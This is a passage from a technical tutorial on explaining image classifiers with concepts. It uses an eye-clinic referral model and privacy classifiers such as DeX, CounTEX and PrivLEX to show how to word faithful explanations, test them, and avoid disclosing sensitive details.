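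| The score tracks haemorrhages | The clinic refits the CAV to new samples of photographs | The main reason in many letters changes from one sample to the next |
| The prediction depends on the score | The clinic plants a stamp or blur and puts it on the concept list | The explanation does not name the planted shortcut |
| The prediction depends on the score | The clinic removes haemorrhages from the photograph, and lowers their score inside the network | The logit falls no more than it does after control edits |
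| The prediction depends on the score | The clinic randomises the upper layers | The explanation gives the same reasons as before |

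## Writing the explanation and giving it to readers

Suppose the clinic now uses its bottleneck model, and the haemorrhage score has passed every test required before the letters can be sent. Someone still has to turn the scores into sentences, and careless wording can make a sound explanation false.

The patient's photograph scored 0.9 for haemorrhages, 0.6 for microaneurysms and 0.2 for blur. The model refers a patient when the probability of "refer" is at least 0.5. The table shows how the prediction changes when the clinic changes the scores.

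| Change to the scores | Logit | Probability of "refer" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 | refer |
| Haemorrhages set to 0 | −0.8 | 0.31 | do not refer |
| Microaneurysms set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | refer |
| Blur set to 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | refer |
| Microaneurysms and blur both set to 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | refer |

### Choosing what the letter mentions

Haemorrhages belong in the letter because the model would not have referred the patient if the haemorrhage score had been zero. Microaneurysms added 0.9 to the logit, but the model would have referred the patient without them, so the letter can leave them out. The last row of the table shows that the haemorrhage score alone still leads to "refer", so this omission is safe. If it didn't, the letter would need a second concept. A letter has room for far fewer concepts than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues set as an upper limit,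 so the clinic should run this check whenever it shortens a list.

A concept's absence is worth mentioning if its presence would have changed the prediction. This patient's photograph was fairly sharp, but the model would have referred them even with a blur score of 1. Another patient scores 1 for haemorrhages and 0 for everything else, which gives a logit of 0.5. Raising blur to 1 would lower the logit to −0.5 and change the prediction, so that patient's letter should mention that the photograph was sharp.

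A low score also differs from no score. The model doesn't score exudates, so a letter that doesn't mention them is no evidence that the eye has none. The patient cannot know that some concepts weren't scored unless the letter lists the ones that were or says that the list was short.

Readers can also misread the numbers. A haemorrhage score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the photograph shows a haemorrhage. If the clinic's graders found haemorrhages in 96 of 100 other photographs with similar scores, the clinic can estimate that the chance is about 96%. The probability of 0.73 is the model's output for the label "refer", and the patient could easily mistake it for their risk of going blind.

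### A misleading letter and a better one

Here is a misleading version:

> Our computer found haemorrhages and microaneurysms in your eye and estimates a 73% chance that you need a specialist. Without the haemorrhages, the estimate would be 31%.

Both percentages come from the model, but the letter misuses them. The word "found" presents two scores as medical findings, although nobody has looked at the photograph and the microaneurysm score was only 0.6. The first sentence also gives the two scores equal weight, although only one of them decided the prediction. The second sentence presents a change in the model's output as a change in the patient's health.

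A better version keeps what the photograph probably shows apart from what changed the prediction:

> A computer program marked your photograph "refer". It gave the photograph a high score for haemorrhages, which are small patches of leaked blood. Eye doctors found haemorrhages in 96 of 100 other photographs with similar scores, but no doctor has checked yours yet. The haemorrhage score decided the result. When we set it to zero and left the other scores unchanged, the program's output fell from 0.73 to 0.31. The program refers patients at 0.5 or above. These numbers do not measure your risk of disease, and the program does not check for every eye problem.

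The first paragraph is based on the graders' work and the second on the calculation. If the clinic had only the graders' work, it would have to drop the second paragraph and say that it did not know whether the haemorrhages affected the result.

The second paragraph mentions the score, not the haemorrhages. "Without haemorrhages in your eye, the program would not have referred you" is a stronger claim. Before writing it, the clinic would have to edit the haemorrhages out of the photograph and run the whole model again.

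### Sentences that begin with "without"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different prediction, as in "without X, the classifier would have chosen Y". In a concept bottleneck model, the clinic can make this change by setting one concept's score to zero. Ordinary classifiers have no such score, so researchers have to change the activation instead.

Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, describe a method called CounTEX that needs no concept images. It takes the direction for "striped" from the text half of CLIP, by subtracting CLIP's vector for "a photo of object" from its vector for "a photo of striped object". One small network, P, translates the classifier's activation a into CLIP's format, and another, Q, translates it back. CounTEX then computes

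h(Q(P(a) + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)),

where h is the rest of the classifier, v₁, v₂ and so on are the concept directions, and the weights w set how much of each concept to add or subtract. It adjusts the weights until the prediction changes to a class that the user has chosen. Penalties favour small weights and a small overall change. If the switch from "refer" to "do not refer" took a weight of −0.6 for haemorrhages and almost nothing for the other concepts, the sentence would be "with less sign of haemorrhage, the classifier would not have referred you".

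One of the team's examples is a photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier mistook for a rhinoceros. CounTEX's explanation was that adding "water" and subtracting "field" would correct the prediction. When the researchers replaced the photograph's background with water, the classifier identified the animal correctly. In the training images, rhinoceroses mostly stood in fields and hippopotamuses were often in water. The test on the photograph itself is good evidence for this one explanation.

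The main comparison is weaker evidence. Kim, Oh and colleagues checked whether CounTEX's weights matched the known differences between two classes, such as a zebra's stripes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CounTEX scored 0.73 to 0.81, and an earlier method that uses concept images scored 0.58 to 0.71. But a classifier might tell the animals apart by their backgrounds instead, and then a faithful explanation could score badly.

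The translation between formats also loses detail. The error was 0.21 to 0.25 on the way into CLIP's format and 0.23 to 0.33 on the way back, compared with about 0.7 to 0.8 between different pictures of the same class. To check whether this loss matters, a clinic could run each activation through P and Q without adding any concept. If that alone changes the prediction, the explanation for that photograph is unreliable.

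### Subtracting what a picture shows

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, which takes its concepts from the picture, whereas CounTEX needs a list of them. DeX explains why a classifier labelled a picture "private", meaning that the owner might not want to share it. A vision-language model describes the picture, and a language model shortens the description to tags such as "man, woman, romantic moment". DeX forms every combination of up to three tags and subtracts each combination's text direction from the list of numbers that represents the picture. If the prediction changes to "public", the combination is a possible explanation. DeX returns up to three of these, favouring combinations that give a confident new prediction, change the picture's numbers only slightly, and differ from one another.

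DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4% of the correctly classified private pictures in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% of those in VISPR. Part of this success may come from the number of attempts, since ten tags give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations of one, two or three. As a control, Baia and Cavallaro made 200 random changes to each picture. When the new prediction had to have a confidence of at least 0.5, at least one random change worked for 22% of PrivacyAlert pictures and 46% of VISPR pictures. At 0.7, these figures fell to 3% and 26%, while DeX's success rate remained high. A confidence threshold therefore removes many meaningless explanations, but not all of them.

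The classifier in these tests is linear, so subtracting a given direction changes its logit by the same amount for every picture. If subtracting "baby" lowers the logit for "private" by 0.8, a picture with a logit of 0.5 becomes "public" whether or not it shows a baby. The sentence "without the baby, this picture would have been public" is therefore reliable only if the "baby" tag is correct. A separate tagging model confirmed 75–77% of the tags in DeX's explanations. It may have missed some correct tags, but a reader without the picture can't tell which tags are correct.

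Baia and Cavallaro also wrote their own version of CounTEX, because the original code was not public, and gave it a fixed list of privacy concepts. This version could change every prediction, but often only by altering more than 50 concepts. The tagging model confirmed only 35% of its top three concepts on PrivacyAlert and 15% on VISPR. That is a good reason to take concepts from the image, although the original CounTEX might have done better.

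The wording of a DeX explanation should match what the method did. For a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency". DeX subtracted all three together, so the explanation should read "without the licence, the woman and the issuing agency together". Writing that each of them mattered would be wrong, because DeX does not look for the smallest set that works. Subtracting "baby" also made a picture less similar to "one year old", so "without the baby" means "without the baby and related things".

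### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write a fluent reason without any of these calculations. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model that checks pictures against a platform's safety rules and returns a label, with or without an explanation depending on the prompt. To train it, the team used another vision-language model to write six questions and answers about each picture. The explanations it learned from therefore describe pictures and rules, and contain no measurements of how SafeVision reaches its labels.

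SafeVision's labels were 92.0% accurate on one of the team's own test sets and 91.3% accurate on the other, but a correct label can come with a false reason. The model can produce a label without writing a reason, as it does in label-only mode. When it writes a reason first, that text may influence the label. A researcher could test this by changing "rifle" to "umbrella" in the explanation and checking whether the label changes.

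A platform could still use such text to tell a user which rule the picture appears to break. It should present the text as a description of the picture, for example "the picture appears to show a rifle, which our rules prohibit". The platform would need evidence about the classifier to say "we removed the picture because our system detected a rifle".

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, try to match free-text explanations to the classifier's activations. The classifier's last layer has one list of weights for each class. The researchers train a small network to turn a phrase for each class, such as "an image of a tench" (a freshwater fish), into that class's weights. The network can then convert any sentence into the same format, so they can compare it with the classifier's activation for an image. While a language model writes an explanation, the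 method tries several possible next words and steers the model towards those that bring the sentence closer to the activation.

This links the sentence to the classifier, but only loosely. In a test, the translation was trained on 900 classes, with 100 held back. With a standard network, it correctly classified 33% of the pictures from the held-back classes when choosing among all 1,000. With several newer networks, the figure was below 10%. The sentence also has to match the whole activation, which includes things that played no part in the prediction. One picture of a pill bottle produced "caffeine glass jars and a teaspoon of garlic powder", apparently because there were jars in the background.

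The method generates several explanations for each picture and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best match. CLIP is a different model from the classifier, so this step favours explanations that describe the picture well over those that faithfully give the classifier's reasons. It also makes one of the evaluation results hard to interpret. With the standard network, the explanations scored 30.6 on CLIP's measure, compared with about 28.5 for earlier systems trained on human explanations, but the method had used the same measure to select them.

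Another test was to generate a new picture from each explanation and compare the classifier's activations for the new and original pictures. The similarity was 0.708, within the earlier systems' range of 0.703 to 0.710. With some newer networks, it was lower than for the earlier systems. Sammani and Deligiannis consider this measure unsuitable for judging meaning, but it is their only measure for these sentences that involves the classifier directly, and it shows no clear advantage over the earlier systems. None of the measures involves removing what the sentence describes and checking whether the prediction changes.

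The team's opening example shows how an explanation can mislead a reader who cannot see the image. A classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation was "fire burning on the volcano lava flows, a bright red glow erupts". Someone who sees the turtle in red light understands the mistake at once, but a reader who has only the sentence will believe that there was lava.

### Is this picture private?

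Classifiers that label pictures "private" or "public" are a useful case study because the explanation may have to be given to someone who should not see the picture. They also show that a list of sensible reasons can hide a very simple decision.

In *Explaining models relating objects and privacy*, Xompero, Bontonou and colleagues studied classifiers that receive no pixels. An object detector looks for 80 kinds of object and passes the classifier how many of each it found and how confident it was. The researchers compared each prediction with the prediction for an empty list of objects and divided the difference among the objects. "Person" mattered far more than any other kind of object. In the best classifier, one confidently detected person favoured "private", while three or more favoured "public".

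The researchers then replaced the classifier with a rule that labels a picture "private" if it contains one or two people. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on private and on public pictures, was 74.1%, compared with 74.3% for the best classifier. This result agrees with the analysis of individual objects, although similar accuracy alone would not prove that the rule and the classifier decide in the same way. An accurate explanation would often be "private, because the program detected one person". A longer list such as "a person, a bed and a chair" would suggest that the classifier had considered the scene. The short version also helps a reader anticipate mistakes, such as missing a photographed document or labeling a picture of a tourist in front of a landmark "private".

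The result applies to classifiers that work from object counts, and a classifier that sees the pixels can use much more information. But people matter in DeX's results too. One of its failures was a picture of six people around a table, tagged "dining table, chairs, cups, bottle, backpacks, conversation, studies". Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people can be enough to make an image "private" in that dataset. If so, the explanation left out the reason, and a reader might think the room was empty.

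Topics offer a richer vocabulary. In *Image-guided topic modeling for interpretable privacy classification*, Baia and Cavallaro group similar pictures into topics and describe each topic with ten words. Their classifier, Priv×ITM, scores how well a new picture matches each topic's words and multiplies the score by a learned weight. It classified 86.9% of PrivacyAlert pictures correctly. An uninterpretable classifier reached 87.9%, and a stronger one they built reached 89.1%, so using topics lowered accuracy only slightly.

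Turning a topic into a sentence is harder. One topic is "beautiful, seductive, lingerie, sensual, stockings, woman, black, side, dark, heels". A picture can match this topic well without showing stockings or heels, so the explanation should present the words as a theme, not a list of contents. The paper also gives the share of each group's pictures that people had labelled private. For the topic "children" the share was only 28%, yet the classifier counted the topic in favour of "private". A sentence such as "people usually consider pictures of children public" would be true of the dataset but contradict how the classifier used the topic.

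Priv×ITM also gives the absence of a topic as a reason for a prediction. For one private picture, the topics "panorama", "wildlife" and "car" had negative contributions, which the researchers took as a sign that the picture showed none of them. But a claim that a topic is absent has to be based on the topic's score, because the contribution also depends on the weight. A score of 0.1 with a weight of −2 and a score of −0.1 with a weight of 2 both give a contribution of −0.2, although the first picture matches the topic better than the second.

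### Legal terms as reasons

*PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) replaces topics with 131 kinds of personal data from a vocabulary based on European law, such as "official ID", "disability" and "physical address". CLIP scores each one, and a linear layer predicts "private" or "public". Balanced accuracy was 83.2% on PrivacyAlert and 88.1% on VISPR, slightly higher than Priv×ITM's on both.

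PrivLEX shows the user the concepts with the highest scores and uses colours to mark whether each one counts towards "private", "public" or neither. A blind reader would need that information in words. More importantly, the list ranks concepts by how well they fit the picture, regardless of the size of their weights. Suppose "official ID" scores 0.9 with a weight of 0, and "physical address" scores 0.4 with a weight of 3. "Official ID" would rank first although it contributed nothing, while "physical address" contributed 1.2 and might not appear at all. PrivLEX uses this ranking because rare concepts can get unreliable weights. The list can support a warning that "this picture may reveal the following personal data", but not the claim that "the classifier chose private because of the following".

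The warning itself may be wrong. PrivLEX always shows at least three concepts, even for pictures where none reaches its threshold. To check CLIP's detection, the team used VISPR's 67 labelled privacy concepts, with descriptions written in a similar legal style. Average precision was 14%, so for a typical concept about six in seven detections were false. The team had set each threshold for the best balanced accuracy, which allows many false detections of a rare concept, so the top few concepts for a picture may be more reliable. Some errors came from ambiguous terms. CLIP matched "residency" to a doctor's residency and "digital fingerprint", a term for tracking a device, to a literal fingerprint.

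The legal vocabulary can also make a pattern the classifier learned from its training labels look like a legal judgement. Concepts related to vehicles counted mostly towards "public" on PrivacyAlert and towards "private" on VISPR because people had labelled the two datasets differently, not because the law differed.

### What the words can disclose

An explanation can reveal the information that hiding the picture was meant to protect. "Private, because it shows a disability and a drug test result" reveals the sensitive details to every reader. If the detection was wrong, the sentence is also a false claim about a person. For a reader who must not know the contents, "private, because it may show health information" is safer, and the full list of detected contents can go to the picture's owner.

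Words can also identify someone when a reader can match them with other records. Of the clinic's 1,000 patients, 200 have haemorrhages, so mentioning a haemorrhage isn't enough to identify anyone. But if 1% of patients have a rare malformation unrelated to haemorrhages, only about two patients will have both. If a letter mentions both, anyone who knows the patients' medical histories could probably work out whose it is.

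Long lists have a similar effect even if every item is common. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than the clinic has patients. Many findings occur together, so some combinations will be common and others will fit a single person. Exact scores are worse, because three scores with two decimals allow more than a million combinations. A clinic that publishes explanations for research should round the scores, keep the lists short and replace rare findings with a broader term. If the rare finding decided the prediction, the broader term should stay in the explanation, or the stated reason will be false.

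The experimental evidence on disclosure comes from pictures rather than lists of concepts. Montenegro and colleagues tested disguised images of patients. The papers on PrivLEX and DeX both deal with private pictures, but neither reports an attempt to identify anyone from the words. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how safe the explanations are to publish.

An attacker might also try to find out whether someone's photograph was in the training data, which would reveal that the person had been a patient. Exact scores could help the attacker, because models are often more confident about images they were trained on. The simpler risk is that someone matches a letter to a patient. To test this, the clinic could remove the names from 200 letters, give them to a staff member with access to the patient records, and count how many the person matches correctly. It should repeat the test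 with shorter lists and rounded scores to see how much these measures help.

### Whether the explanation helps its reader

We can learn little from the existing user studies about readers who can't see the picture. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study and in the VisionLogic study, the people who had to predict a classifier's answers saw the pictures. The bird experts who ranked Finzel and colleagues' explanations also had heatmaps, and they judged how useful the explanations were without having to predict anything or find an error.

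Adebayo and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether concepts help people notice a fault, but its participants judged a whole classifier and needed a warning as well. None of these four studies gave people a concept explanation for a single picture without also showing them the picture.

Seeing the picture probably makes an explanation look more useful than it would be on its own. Someone who sees the red turtle can correct "lava", and someone who sees six people at a table can add them to a list of chairs and cups. Sakib and colleagues interviewed blind people, but the interviews did not cover concept explanations of a classifier.

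The clinic could run the missing experiment with volunteers who have agreed to share their photographs. It would prepare 100 letters, 50 of them giving a reason that its tests have shown to be false. One group of eye doctors would see each letter with its photograph, another would see only the letter, and both would mark the letters they doubted. Suppose the first group caught 40 of the false reasons, while the second caught 25 but also doubted 25 of the correct ones. The second group would then be doing no better than chance.

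A letter to patients needs a different test, because even a careful letter can fail if they misread it. After patients read the better version, the clinic could ask them whether a doctor had confirmed the bleeding, what would have changed the program's result, and whether 0.73 was their risk of disease. If many mistake 0.73 for their risk, the clinic should leave out both numbers and write "without the high haemorrhage score, the program would not have referred you".
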